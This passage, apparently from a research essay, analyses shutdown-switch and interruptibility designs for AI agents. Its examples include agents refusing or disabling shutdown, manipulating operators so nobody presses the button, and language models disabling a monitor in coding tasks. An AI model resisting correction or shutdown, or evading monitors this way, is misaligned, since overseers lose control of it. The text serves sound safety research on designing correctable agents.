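| Leader plays C | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The follower does best by matching the leader. If the follower can see the leader's move, the leader plays S and gets 4.80, since playing C would bring only 3.20. If they move at the same time, the leader does better with C whatever the follower does, so both play C and the leader gets 3.20.

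Now suppose that the follower sees the wrong move 1% of the time. If the leader is certain to play S, a follower who sees C will conclude that the signal is wrong and play S anyway. But a leader who knows that the follower will play S regardless can switch to C and get 6.40. So there is no equilibrium in which the leader always plays S. The only equilibrium without random choices is for both to play C, however rare wrong signals are.

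van Damme and Hurkens (1997) reply in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that the result depends on excluding random choices. They show that Bagwell's game always has an equilibrium with random choices that is close to the commitment outcome when the noise is small. In the version above, with 1% noise, the leader plays S 99% of the time. A follower who sees S plays S, and one who sees C plays S about 49% of the time. After seeing C, the follower thinks there is an even chance that the signal is wrong, and at those odds S and C are equally good. The leader gets about 4.78, almost the full 4.80.

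Huck and Müller tested the game on students, with 20 leaders at each level of noise. With 1% noise, 13 leaders played S in the first round and 19 in the fifth. With 10% noise, the number rose from 7 to 14. Real players therefore seem to keep most of the advantage of commitment after some practice.

Mistakes by the leader can restore the advantage even without deliberate random choices. Suppose the leader means to play S but plays C by accident with probability δ, while the signal is wrong with probability ε. A follower who sees C should believe it if δ is greater than ε. The follower then responds to the signal, and the leader does best by meaning to play S. As with the lost signals and rejected presses, only the ratio of δ to ε matters.

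Later work is also divided. *The Fragility of Commitment* finds that a small cost of observing the leader also destroys the value of commitment in many standard games, but that the value returns if players are not fully rational. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, lets the follower pay for a more precise signal and finds an equilibrium with random choices that fully preserves the value of commitment. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extend the analysis to many players and show that equilibria with small noise approximate at least one subgame perfect outcome of the game without noise, except for unusual combinations of payoffs. Armstrong's design may fall under that exception because it deliberately creates ties.

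For a switch, the designer is the leader and the agent is the follower. An agent that is certain the designer built in failures will dismiss any contrary evidence as noise. The designer could then secretly install a perfect switch, keeping the good behavior and avoiding the harm. An agent that can work this out has reason to doubt that the failures exist. Chen and colleagues describe the same weakness in decision markets, where a manager must be willing to sometimes hire the slower of two developers, which they call "simply not credible behavior". According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), forecasters don't need to know the exact probabilities, but they must trust that every option has some chance of being chosen.

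Testing the switch is a poor way to earn this trust when ε is small. A switch that fails once in 10,000 presses on average has a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 tests without a failure, and about a 5% chance of getting through 30,000. The designer would do better to let the agent or an independent auditor examine the device that produces the failures and work out its odds from how it is built.

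## Shrinking the chance while the agent learns

An agent with a full description of its switch can work out the value of the failure branch without ever seeing a failure, but an agent that learns by trial and error can't. It estimates an action's value by averaging the outcomes it got when it took that action, so the average is undefined for an action it has never taken. A learning agent therefore needs failures to happen often enough to learn from, which setting ε above zero doesn't guarantee.

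In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) studied this for reinforcement learning, in which an agent receives a numerical reward after each step and learns to collect as much as it can. Their opening example is a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time, it rains while the robot is outside, and somebody has to shut it down and carry it in, so it gets no reward. The reward for outdoor work hasn't changed, but the robot learns from the interruptions as if they were part of the task, which gives it more reason to stay indoors.

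Orseau and Armstrong want the agent to learn as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. An interruption is milder than an objective switch, because it overrides the agent's actions temporarily without changing its objective. But in both cases, the agent needs to learn what its work would be worth if the button had no effect.

### Why deleting the interruptions doesn't work

Deleting every training episode in which somebody interrupted the agent doesn't always remove the bias that interruptions cause. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, an online post, gives a small example. The discount factor γ is a number below 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward for each step of delay. The agent can choose b, which is worth γ/2, or a, which leads to either a good state worth 2/3 or a bad state. These states are worth 1/3 on average, so a is worth γ/3 and the agent should choose b.

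Now people interrupt the agent whenever it reaches the bad state, and the designer deletes those episodes. In the remaining data, a always leads to the good state, so the agent values it at 2γ/3. With γ = 0.9, the estimate for a rises from 0.3 to 0.6, while b is worth 0.45, so the agent switches to a, which makes interruptions more likely. The bias remains if people interrupt with any constant probability close enough to 1. The coin-toss example involved a similar mistake, because the cases where nobody pressed the button were not a fair sample.

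More selective deletion can work. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) consider several agents that learn at the same time. In their example, Adam often overrides his self-driving car to brake, but not when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Both cars get more reward for going fast, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely, and Adam stops braking. Giving each car a safely interruptible algorithm designed for a single agent wouldn't prevent this, because Bob's car learns from interruptions to Adam's. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that agents that can detect interruptions can remove individual observations so that the remaining ones have the same transition probabilities as without interruptions.

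### A button that sometimes has no effect

Orseau and Armstrong keep all the data and change the agent instead. Their design has a rule for when to start an interruption, for instance when an operator sends a signal or the robot gets too close to a cliff. It also has an interruption policy, which is what the agent does while interrupted, such as standing still. The last ingredient is a number θ between 0 and 1. When the rule calls for an interruption, the agent takes an action with probability

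θ × (its probability under the interruption policy) + (1 − θ) × (its probability under the agent's own policy).

Orseau and Armstrong stress that θ is the chance that a press of the button takes effect, not the chance that somebody presses it, and that it belongs to the agent rather than its environment. So 1 − θ corresponds to the failure probability ε, except that it changes over time. The agent's own policy counts as safely interruptible if, for any starting rule and any interruption policy, some sequence of θ values rising to 1 lets the agent learn to act as well as the best policy without interruptions. This definition concerns the limit, so interruptions may bias the agent at first, as long as the bias eventually disappears.

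A two-state example shows why an agent shouldn't simply maximize its expected reward with interruptions. Each step of delay halves a reward's value. In state 1, action a gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent to state 2, while action b gives 0.9 and keeps it in state 1. In state 2, a gives 1 and b gives 0. People always press the button in state 2, and if the press takes effect, the agent must take b.

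Without interruptions, the agent does best by always taking a, which is worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, or 2. Staying in state 1 and taking b forever is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. With interruptions, an agent that starts with a gets 1 immediately, then 1 with probability 1 − θ in state 2, and at most 1 at every later step. So the value of starting with a is at most

1 + ½ × (1 − θ) + ½ = 2 − θ/2.

This is 1.75 at θ = 0.5 and 1.5 at θ = 1. An agent that accounts for the interruptions therefore prefers the 1.8 and stays in state 1, where nobody interrupts it. An agent that plans as though there were no interruptions keeps entering state 2 and letting people stop it.

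### Two ways of learning from the same interruption

Whether a learning agent ends up with the 2 or the 1.8 depends on how it updates its estimates. For example, suppose an agent chooses a in state 1, earns 1, and is then forced to take b in state 2. It currently values a in state 2 at 2 and b at 1.

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, moves its estimate of an action's value toward a target equal to the reward plus the discounted value of the best action available in the next state, whether or not the agent took that action. Its target for a in state 1 is 1 + ½ × 2 = 2, the same as without the interruption. Sarsa, another standard algorithm, uses the value of the action the agent actually took, so its target is 1 + ½ × 1 = 1.5. As θ rises, interruptions account for more of Sarsa's targets, so its estimate for a falls below 1.8 and the agent learns to stay in state 1.

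Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not, provided that there are finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, rewards are bounded, and the agent explores enough. They also make Sarsa safely interruptible with a small change. Its update uses a next action drawn from the agent's own policy, even if an interruption forced a different one. In the example, this usually gives 2 again. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) finds a similar split more widely. Some common algorithms ignore changes to their actions, while others avoid, to varying degrees, changes that reduce their reward.

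Even Q-learning fails if θ is always 1. The agent then always takes b in state 2, so its estimate for a there stays at its starting value. If the software starts all estimates at 0, state 2 looks worth at most 1, the most b could be worth there. Entering state 2 then looks worth at most 1 + ½ × 1 = 1.5, and the agent stays in state 1, as Sarsa does. A high enough starting value would have led it to the right policy, so, as with the undefined compensation term, the agent's behavior depends on whatever number the software happened to fill in.

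### How slowly the chance has to shrink

Q-learning reaches the right values only if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Agents typically do this by usually taking the action that looks best and occasionally a random one, with the random choices becoming rarer over time. In a state where people always press the button, the agent can try the action that looks worse only if the press has no effect and the agent also happens to choose at random, so the chances of these two events multiply.

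For this reason, one of Orseau and Armstrong's schedules uses square roots. On the nth visit to a state, the agent obeys a press with probability θ = 1 − c/√n and explores with a probability proportional to 1/√n. The chance that it both ignores the press and explores is then proportional to 1/n. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the agent never stops learning about either action. If the chances of ignoring and exploring each shrank like 1/n, their product would shrink like 1/n². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65, so the agent would only ever do both together a few times.

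They use a slower schedule, θ = 1 − 1/log(t + 1), where t counts all steps, for an ideal agent that no computer could run. This agent considers every deterministic computable environment and acts on the first one in its list that fits its experience so far. To rule out a wrong candidate, it may need to explore for several steps in a row without being interrupted. If the chance of ignoring a press shrank like 1/√t, the expected number of uninterrupted exploratory runs would be finite for each length of two steps or more. With the logarithm, the expected number is infinite for every fixed length.

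The table compares the two schedules, with c = 1 and a press on every visit or step.

| Presses so far | Square root: chance of ignoring the next | Square root: total ignored | Logarithm: chance of ignoring the next | Logarithm: total ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 19 | 22% | 30 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 199 | 11% | 1,250 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 2,000 | 7% | 78,600 |

With the logarithmic schedule, the chance of ignoring an interruption wouldn't fall to 1% until about 10⁴³ steps. An earlier version of the ideal agent explored less often and would have needed an even slower schedule, θ = 1 − 1/log(log t), which Orseau and Armstrong call "unsatisfyingly slow". At a million steps, that agent would still ignore 38% of interruptions.

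The square-root schedule looks much better, but the agent also learns less under it. Of the 2,000 presses the agent ignores in a million visits, only about 7 would lead it to test the action that looks worse, assuming it has two actions and explores with probability 1/√n. The number of tests is guaranteed to grow forever, but it grows very slowly.

El Mhamdi and colleagues use similar schedules for several agents and acknowledge that convergence is very slow. They point out that the schedules are built for the worst case, in which the operator tries to interrupt all the agents at every step, and that a faster one may work in practice. This seems right, because if people press the button on only one visit in a hundred, the agent gets plenty of experience from the other 99, provided the visits are similar. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ could rise faster and still have some guarantee.

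Armstrong's *Off-policy Monte Carlo agents with variable behaviour policies* shows that, for at least one type of learner, there is a limit to how fast the chance can shrink. A Monte Carlo agent learns from an episode's total reward only after the episode ends. To correct for interruptions, it weights each episode by the episode's probability under the agent's own policy divided by its probability with interruptions. Decision markets use the same kind of inverse-probability weighting to pay their experts. Armstrong proves that the agent learns the right values if its chance of ignoring an interruption in the nth episode is 1/log n. If the chance is 1/(n log n), the agent can fail to learn them, even though every possible episode still occurs infinitely often.

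His counterexample has a state in which action a gives a reward of −1 and action b gives −3. The agent's own policy chooses each half the time, so the right value is −2, but an interruption forces b. If the agent first gets to take a in episode 1,000, that episode has a weight of 1,000 × log 1,000, or about 6,900, while each of the 999 earlier episodes has a weight of about ½. The weighted average jumps from −3 to about −1.1. It then drifts back towards −3 until the next such episode, whose weight is again greater than that of all earlier episodes combined. Dividing by the number of episodes instead of the total weight is worse, since the estimate in episode 1,000 would be about −8.4 and later jumps would be larger.

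Armstrong's proof of convergence doesn't extend to a chance that shrinks as 1/√n, although that is slow enough for Q-learning. A designer therefore needs to know how the agent learns before choosing a schedule.

Whether the agent ignores one press also has to be independent of whether it ignores the others. In an appendix, Armstrong describes a route with two points where people interrupt the agent, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for each interruption it ignores. In every episode, it ignores exactly one of the two, with equal probability. Each interruption fails half the time, far more often than in any of the schedules above. But the agent never collects both rewards in one episode, so it never learns that the route is worth 2.

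### An emergency button that people can't rely on

When the paper came out, readers objected to Armstrong that people can't trust the button in an emergency if the agent has to ignore some presses in order to learn. He replied that he and Orseau define interruptibility by whether the agent converges on the best policy. Convergence requires enough exploration to rule out θ = 1, but they want θ to approach 1 so that people can interrupt the agent in practice. He accepts the conflict and offers this limit as a compromise, and the table shows how long people might have to wait for θ to get close to it.

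If an agent will eventually stop learning, designers have a better option. They can train it without interruptions until it has found a good policy, then install a button that always works. Orseau and Armstrong mention this option, but they are mainly interested in agents that keep learning as their environment changes. Their own method also has trouble with such agents, because its theorems assume a fixed environment. If the environment changes after a million visits, the agent will by then be ignoring very few button presses, and it needs to ignore presses to learn about the new environment.

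*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets a much stricter standard. It defines interruptibility as people's ability to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and asks developers to put the controls outside the agent's reasoning loop. A button with a 7% chance of doing nothing doesn't meet this standard. A designer could add a second, completely reliable stop for emergencies. But if the agent keeps learning from the episodes this stop cuts short, θ is effectively 1 in those situations, so people would have to use the stop rarely or accept some bias.

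Returning control to an agent can cause problems even when the interruption itself goes well. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, 2026) simulated a drone whose navigation system has a memory. During an override, the memory keeps updating on a flight path the system didn't choose, and a collision becomes more likely once the system regains control. The best of their three redesigned systems reduced these collisions by 74%. Safe interruptibility in Orseau and Armstrong's sense doesn't address this problem, because it concerns what interruptions teach an agent during training.

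### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Hudson first posted the corrigibility transformation in October 2025 and revised it in August 2026. An accompanying post, *Defining corrigible and useful goals*, objects that safe interruptibility depends on the agent having an incomplete picture of the world. The proofs work because the state the agent reasons about includes neither people's requests nor the agent's own policy. An agent that understood its situation would know that people might interrupt it and could plan around that. Hudson wants a method that still works when the agent understands everything, so the transformation changes what the agent is rewarded for.

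It first gives the agent a free way to refuse. Every action comes in two versions, one that rejects any update people send during the action and one that accepts it. An update can be a new objective or a shutdown. The agent then predicts how much reward it would collect in the long run, under its original goal, if it took the action and rejected updates. Write this prediction as Q(action, reject). The new reward is

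Q(action, reject) for the version that rejects, and

Q(action, reject) + δ for the version that accepts,

where δ is the tie-breaking bonus. The agent receives this reward as soon as it has chosen, before the action has any effect, and cares about nothing after that. Long-term consequences still count, but only through the prediction.

Hudson illustrates this with an agent that has to cross a tile on its way to a target. The tile may trigger a shutdown request, but the agent can press a button to disable the tile. Suppose the target is worth 10, the detour to the button subtracts 1, and the tile triggers the request 90% of the time.

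| Choice | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation, with δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the target and reject | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight to the target and accept | 1 | 10.1 |
| Disable the tile first and reject | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the tile first and accept | 9 | 9.1 |

Under the original goal, the agent would go straight to the target and refuse to shut down. If it couldn't refuse, it would disable the tile. After the transformation, it does best by going straight to the target and accepting shutdown. It can refuse without losing any reward, so the detour to disable the tile never helps. The reward for accepting is based on what it would get by refusing, so it loses nothing by shutting down. It gets δ whether or not a request arrives, so it also has no reason to provoke one.

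In Armstrong's design, the failure branch happens by chance. Here the agent can cause it by refusing, which gives Q(action, reject) a definite meaning. Hudson contrasts this with asking a model to predict what would happen if a shutdown that nothing can resist didn't take place. Only bizarre scenarios could explain that, such as the model living in a simulation, and estimates based on them would vary wildly. When the agent can turn down the request, it can predict what would follow in ordinary circumstances. If the refusal might fail, Hudson suggests predicting the reward given that it succeeds. Success is very likely, so this prediction doesn't depend on bizarre scenarios.

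### When refusals disappear from the data

The transformation rewards accepting more than refusing in every situation. If training works, the agent stops refusing, so it gets no new evidence about what happens when it refuses. The neural network would still output a number for Q(action, reject), but nothing would correct that number if it were wrong. Since the agent chooses between actions by comparing these predictions, errors could affect everything it does, including whether it takes the detour.

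In an appendix on implementation, Hudson warns that the agent may stop rejecting updates entirely, and proposes building in a small probability of rejection. The appendix applies this probability to the version of the action that already rejects, but Hudson must mean the version that accepts, as in the main text. Hudson also writes in the main text that the probability of acceptance decreases during training, but this must mean the probability of rejection, because otherwise the agent would become less obedient as it learned. So an agent that chooses to accept an update will occasionally reject it anyway. This is the same kind of built-in failure chance as Armstrong's, although Hudson introduces it to produce training data.

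How often forced rejections are needed depends partly on when people send updates. When nobody sends one, accepting and rejecting have the same consequences, so the agent can use the outcome to improve both predictions. If people send updates at random, these cases are a representative sample and may be all the agent needs. But people usually correct an agent because something is going wrong. An agent that learned about rejection only from cases without an update would overrate actions that tend to end in a correction, just as it would if its designer had deleted the interrupted episodes.

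As a partial remedy, Hudson suggests that when an accepted update cuts an episode short, the agent can fill in the rest with its own prediction for taking the same last action but refusing the update. This removes the worst of the bias by keeping the episode in the data. However, the agent then learns from its own predictions about cases in which it has no experience of refusing. According to the post, only a real refusal can show whether those predictions are right.

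The post conjectures that the frequency of forced rejections could go to zero over time, but gives no proof or schedule. Armstrong's Monte Carlo result is a reason for caution because it shows that a chance can shrink too quickly even when every kind of episode keeps occurring. The result isn't conclusive here, since Hudson's agent updates its predictions step by step rather than weighting whole episodes.

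Hudson also suggests drawing each rejection independently, so that people can repeat a request for an important update. If each request has a 1% chance of rejection and there is time to make two, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000.

A reader of the post objected that the agent would have to spend many training steps in a setting where it can resist updates, which seems feasible only in a simulation. Hudson replied that training could start from a model that already understands the world well, which would shorten the process, and that the dangers of training outside a simulation are not specific to this method. The first part of the reply is reasonable, but the second is less convincing because this method, unlike most, requires the agent to turn down corrections during training.

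### What the experiments tested

Hudson tested the transformation on small neural networks in two gridworlds, simple simulations where an agent moves between squares. In the first, the agent has to cross two shutdown tiles to reach a goal worth 32. Each tile shuts it down with 90% probability. One is an official channel for shutdown requests, which the agent can refuse, and the other is not. Each tile has a button that disables it. The agent should disable the unofficial tile, leave the official one alone, and shut down if asked.

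Hudson compared five versions of the agent, training each 64 times. One used actor-critic learning, a standard method in which one part of the network chooses actions and another predicts their value. Two others added a reward for shutting down on request, set to 2 in one version and 128 in the other. The fourth could not refuse, and the fifth used the transformation with δ = 8. The table shows how often each version accepted an official shutdown at the end of training, depending on whether the unofficial tile was switched on at the start.

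| Version | Accepted shutdown, both tiles on | Accepted shutdown, only the official tile on |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 6% | 8% |
| Small reward for shutdown | 6% | 8% |
| Large reward for shutdown | 9% | 9% |
| No way to refuse | 0% | 2% |
| Corrigibility transformation | 89% | 92% |

Because the tile sends its request only 90% of the time, the transformed agent accepted nearly every request it got. The standard agent refused in 78% and 86% of runs. The agent that couldn't refuse went out of its way to disable the official tile in 63% and 80% of runs, so removing the option to refuse led it to resist in a different way. When the official tile was off, the transformed agent always reached the goal, so the transformation didn't make it worse at its task.

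In the second gridworld, the agent earns a reward of 1 for every fruit it picks, ripe or unripe. Some of the unripe fruit is under supervision, and picking it triggers an update 90% of the time. If the agent accepts the update, a different policy that avoids unripe fruit takes over. Ideally, the agent picks fruit without regard to supervision and accepts any update that follows. Hudson trained each version 32 times and tested it in 1,024 random layouts at each of three fruit densities.

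The transformed agent's acceptance rate was 98% when fruit was plentiful or moderately common and 95% when it was scarce, while the standard agent's was about 5% throughout. An agent given a large reward for updates did almost as well when fruit was plentiful, at 96%, but its rate was only 74% when fruit was scarce. The reward also led it to pass up ripe fruit right next to it to look for supervised fruit. As before, the agent with no way to refuse avoided the trigger. It picked between 0.3 and 0.7 pieces of supervised fruit per test, compared with about 8 for the standard agent.

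Hudson also tested the idea on three large language models. They disabled a monitor in 1% of coding tasks when the prompt described the transformed goal, compared with 73% when it described the original goal.

None of these experiments varied the failure probability, and Hudson doesn't report using forced rejections in either gridworld. The 90% is the chance that a tile or a fruit sends a request, and it stayed the same. In the first gridworld, the agent also had many real refusals to learn from, since training began with 512 episodes in which it rejected every shutdown. It then learned from its own choices for only 1,024 episodes. The results are good evidence that the transformed reward produces the right behavior while the predictions are fresh, but the training was probably too short to show whether the predictions would decay.

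Orseau and Armstrong's paper is theoretical, so it doesn't test any schedule for θ either. A direct test would take little compute. One could train Hudson's gridworld agent for much longer with rejection rates such as 10%, 1% and zero, then force some refusals and measure how far the agent's predictions are from what happens.

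## Making the failure branch resemble the case it stands for

The designer wants the term E(u | Press, failure) in the switch formula to measure what the agent's work would be worth under u if the press had made no difference. But people who press a button and see nothing happen rarely carry on as before. They press again, cut the power, call for help or panic. An accurate estimate of the term includes the effects of these reactions, so it can be the wrong number to use, and the agent will take those effects into account when it plans.

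Suppose u is worth 10 if nobody presses the button but only 7 after a failed press, because people then find other ways to obstruct the agent. The chance of a press is 50%. With Armstrong's compensation, a press is worth 7 to the agent whether or not the switch works, so it expects

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 7 = 8.5.

If the agent could make sure that nobody pressed, it would expect 10. It would therefore gain 1.5 by preventing a press, and it will do so if it loses less than that in the process. The calculation doesn't contain ε, so a more reliable switch doesn't help. At ε = 0.000001, people would react to a failed press only once in two million such situations, but the agent plans as if every press led to that reaction. If people instead responded to a failure by giving the agent more freedom, so that u was 12, the agent would gain 1 by making sure of a press.

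A gap creates this motive only if the failed press causes the gap. Suppose people press the button in bad weather, when the work is worth 7 whether or not they press, and leave it alone in good weather, when the work is worth 10. The agent again expects 8.5. Blocking the button wouldn't change the weather or this expectation, so the agent has no reason to block it. The designer should therefore compare a failed press with what would have happened in the same circumstances without a press, not with the days on which nobody pressed.

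Changing what happens after a failed press is safer than adding the missing 3 to the compensation. Adding 3 would make a successful switch worth 10, the same as no press, but the agent can influence the size of the gap. If it found a way to soften people's reaction, so that u was worth 9 after a failed press, a successful switch would be worth 12 and the agent would want one. Setting the compensation from the unpressed case instead would bring back the problem with the coin toss, where the agent built an arm to decide when the button went unpressed.

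### A three-sided die

A design by the researcher Jessica Taylor lets chance override the button in both directions. A hidden three-sided die determines whether the button responds to people. The designer picks a constant q between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the agent gives to u.

| Roll | Probability | Effect on the button | The agent's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | ε | A hidden mechanism keeps it up, however hard anybody pushes | q × u |
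| b | ε | A hidden mechanism pushes it down | (1 − q) × v |
| Neither | 1 − 2ε | It responds to people as usual | 0 |

The agent sees the button but not the die. If the button is down, the roll can't have been a, so only b matters to the agent, and it maximizes v. By the same reasoning, it maximizes u if the button is up. It does this even though the roll is nearly always neither a nor b, which lets people control it in the ordinary way.

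Before the button moves, the agent maximizes a weighted average of u and v. It gathers resources that would help with either and puts off important decisions until it knows which objective applies. With q close to 1, it plans almost entirely for u, much as Armstrong's agent does. It has no reason to push the button or guard it, because doing either makes no difference after a roll of a or b, and the agent gets 0 after any other roll. The probability of a press no longer affects the agent's calculation, which seems to remove the motive in the example with 10 and 7. But Taylor found two problems with the design.

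The first is that the agent makes bad bets. Its objective counts only cases in which the die controls the button, so it acts as if the button's position had nothing to do with what people want. Suppose the operator wants to press half the time, q is ½, and money is worth the same under u and v. The agent is offered a ticket that pays 10 if the button's position doesn't match the operator's wishes. A roll of a produces a mismatch when she wants to press, and a roll of b produces one when she doesn't, so the chance is one half after either roll. The agent therefore values the ticket at 5 and will pay 4 for it. In reality, the button matches her wishes unless the die interferes, so the chance of a mismatch is ε. At ε = 0.000001, the ticket pays 0.00001 on average.

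A theorem in the 2017 paper by Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke shows how general this is. Take an event Z whose probability the agent can't change, and give the agent a constant utility c whenever Z happens. Its expected utility is

P(Z) × c + P(not Z) × (its expected utility if Z doesn't happen).

The agent can influence only the last factor, so it behaves exactly like an agent that is certain Z will never happen. If Z is a coin landing heads, the agent will bet on tails at any odds, because losing the bet doesn't lower its utility.

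Armstrong's switch formula has the same weakness. Suppose that before anybody presses the button, the agent can give up 0.99 units of u for a ticket that returns 1 unit if somebody presses and the switch fails. If nobody presses, the agent gets its 0.99 back. The agent plans as though every press will fail, so it expects to gain 0.01 from a press and buys the ticket. But the ticket is worthless in nearly every case where somebody presses. The same problem arises with any preparation that is useful only if the switch fails.

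In the discussion of a later design, *a shutdown problem proposal*, Taylor pointed out that the agent would make the same bets and could lose money to an agent with ordinary beliefs. She didn't think this was necessarily fatal, because an agent that accepts correction will probably be inefficient in some ways. The proposal's author suggested adding a component that bets against the rest of the agent using realistic probabilities, but had no argument about whether this component would give the agent a reason to influence the button. Another commenter objected that bad bets violate the original problem's requirement that the agent otherwise be as capable as before.

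### Stopping people from resisting

Taylor's second problem, which she credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky, is another form of the gap between 10 and 7. If the roll is a and people try to press the button, it stays up, and they may try to shut the agent down another way, such as with bombs (Taylor's example). With the earlier numbers, people try half the time, so u averages 8.5 after a roll of a. The agent can raise this to 10 by making sure that nobody resists, for instance through psychological manipulation. If doing so lowers u and v by the same amount, it is worthwhile whenever that amount is below 1.5 × q, or 0.75 when q is ½.

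The die makes the agent indifferent to the button's position, but not to what people try to do to the button. The agent can prevent the fight just as well by distracting the operator so that she never reaches for the button as by disarming her afterwards. Taylor considers telling people not to resist, but thinks this would be fragile and unrealistic. She traces both problems to the agent ignoring nearly all the real probability, which distorts its view of how people's intentions relate to the button.

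Armstrong and O'Rourke state a formal condition that the second problem violates. Their general version of the design also uses rare events to turn each reward on, and it requires each event to be statistically independent of the reward it turns on. In Taylor's example the event and the reward are not independent, because a roll of a leads to fights that lower u.

The paper's main example meets the condition. A robot at a concert is supposed to give wristbands to customers who are old enough to drink, and later serves drinks at the bar. It earns 1 for serving somebody with a wristband and loses 1 for serving somebody without. It also loses 1 if it asks a customer for identification, or if a person checks a customer's age and finds that the robot made a mistake. People check only 1% of customers, chosen at random. Half of customers are old enough, and the robot can guess a customer's age group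 from their looks with two-thirds accuracy. It earns about 0.50 per customer if it gives wristbands only to those who look old enough and 0.99 if it gives them to everybody, so it gives everybody a wristband.

The remedy is to count a drink only if a person checked the customer's age, and to give a reward of 1 if the customer was old enough and −1 if not. Wristbands then no longer create sales that count, and the robot gives both wristbands and drinks only to customers it believes are old enough. The 1% who are checked can represent everybody else because a check doesn't change what happens at the bar. If the staff sent home everybody they checked, no drink would ever count, and the robot would have no reason to serve the other 99% properly. People who cut the power after a failed press cause the same problem in the failure branch.

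### Hiding a rare failure behind a common one

Armstrong considers a signal that turns an AI on, with a tiny probability ε that a random event blocks it. If the signal doesn't get through, people may decide that something so improbable means all their models are wrong, and do something wild. Or they may be embarrassed and turn the AI on anyway. In both cases, the world in which the signal fails no longer sensibly represents a world without the AI. Armstrong has suggested a way to make people react more calmly.

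His solution is to put a second, more common failure in front of the rare one. The signal first passes through a stage that blocks it 1% of the time, and then through the stage that blocks it with probability ε. People can see that the signal didn't arrive, but not where it stopped. The chance that the common failure was responsible is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × ε) = 1 / (1 + 99ε).

| ε | Chance that a failure is the common kind |
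|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.3% |
| 0.001 | 91.0% |
| 0.0001 | 99.0% |
| 0.000001 | 99.99% |

When ε is small, people who see a failure should therefore assume it is the common kind and act accordingly. The AI can know about the whole arrangement, because its objective refers to the rare failure and only people need to be unable to tell the two kinds apart.

An objective switch could use the same device. After a press, the signal has to pass both stages, and if either blocks it, the agent keeps pursuing u. The compensation term uses the value of u after a block at the second stage. Unlike in Armstrong's case, the agent is running after a failure, so its behavior could reveal which stage blocked the signal. But it has no reason to act differently in the two cases, because it is maximizing u in both and people react in the same way. Records could also reveal the stage. A log that the AI can't alter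 helps the operator rule out sabotage, but here it would have to show that the device blocked the signal without showing at which stage.

The drawback is that the switch fails about one time in a hundred, so people should expect about 10 failures in 1,000 presses, compared with 0.001 when ε is one in a million and there is no common failure. Armstrong warns against using the method where a failure would be extremely dangerous. In his example, a failure leaves the AI switched off, which is harmless. But a failed objective switch leaves the AI running with an objective that people wanted to replace, so a 1% failure rate makes sense only if the AI can't do much damage before people deal with it some other way.

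A common failure rate below 1% can be enough to hide the rare failure. For people to be 99% sure that a failure is the common kind, the common kind has to be about 99 times as likely as the rare one. At ε = 0.00001, a common failure rate of 0.1% is enough. Armstrong also chose 1% because he wanted failures to be likely enough that people would think seriously about them in advance and make commitments or take out insurance, so that they wouldn't just try again immediately after a failure.

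An objective switch may not need the rare stage. If people react the same way to both kinds of failure, the common kind already gives E(u | Press, failure) a definite value, and its probability cancels just as ε does. The rare stage is more useful when the common failures are ordinary faults. If a switch already loses 1% of its signals to network trouble, the designer could hide a rare, purpose-built failure among those losses while barely making the switch less reliable, as long as people can't find out whether the network was working. The designer can then make the rare failure depend on pure chance, which may be impossible for network faults.

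Hiding the rare failure prevents panic, but people still have whatever reason they had for pressing. They wanted to replace the agent's objective, and the agent still has it. For the failure branch to be worth 10, they would have to leave the agent alone, as if they had never pressed. Suppose they agree in advance to do this but break the agreement after a fraction r of failures, and breaking it costs the agent 3. Avoiding a press that has a 50% chance of happening is then worth

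0.5 × 3 × r.

If people always break the agreement, this is 1.5, as before. If they keep it nine times out of ten, it is 0.15, so even a small loss from interfering with the button would deter the agent. But people are most likely to break the agreement in an emergency. An agent that expects this will still give up almost 3 to avoid an otherwise certain press in an emergency, when people most need the button.

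### When the world punishes experiments

An agent can go badly wrong when others treat its rare actions as special. *Troll Bridge*, an online post that credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, shows this with a thought experiment about an agent that wants to cross a bridge. Crossing safely is worth 10 and staying put is worth 0. A troll blows up the bridge, for a payoff of −10, if the agent crosses for a reason the troll considers stupid. In the version for learning agents, crossing as a random experiment counts as a stupid reason.

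Suppose a simple learning agent experiments in 2% of rounds, tossing a coin to decide whether to cross. In the other rounds it does whatever looks best. If it starts out estimating that crossing is worth −1, it crosses only as an experiment, in about 1% of rounds, and the bridge blows up every time. Its estimate falls to −10 and stays there. Its data are correct, but they all come from experiments, and if it had ever crossed on purpose, it would have got 10.

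If the same agent starts out thinking that crossing is worth 5, it crosses on purpose in 98% of rounds. Barring an early run of bad luck, its estimate settles at

(0.98 × 10 − 0.01 × 10) / 0.99 ≈ 9.8,

and it keeps crossing. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, a later post, therefore treats punished experiments as a milder problem than the original Troll Bridge, since they trap only learners that begin as pessimists.

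The original problem traps agents that reason logically, whatever they believe at first. These agents follow a rule that if they are ever certain they won't take an action, they take it. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of this rule. The rule keeps every action possible, so that the agent can reason about its consequences. A built-in switch failure serves a similar purpose.

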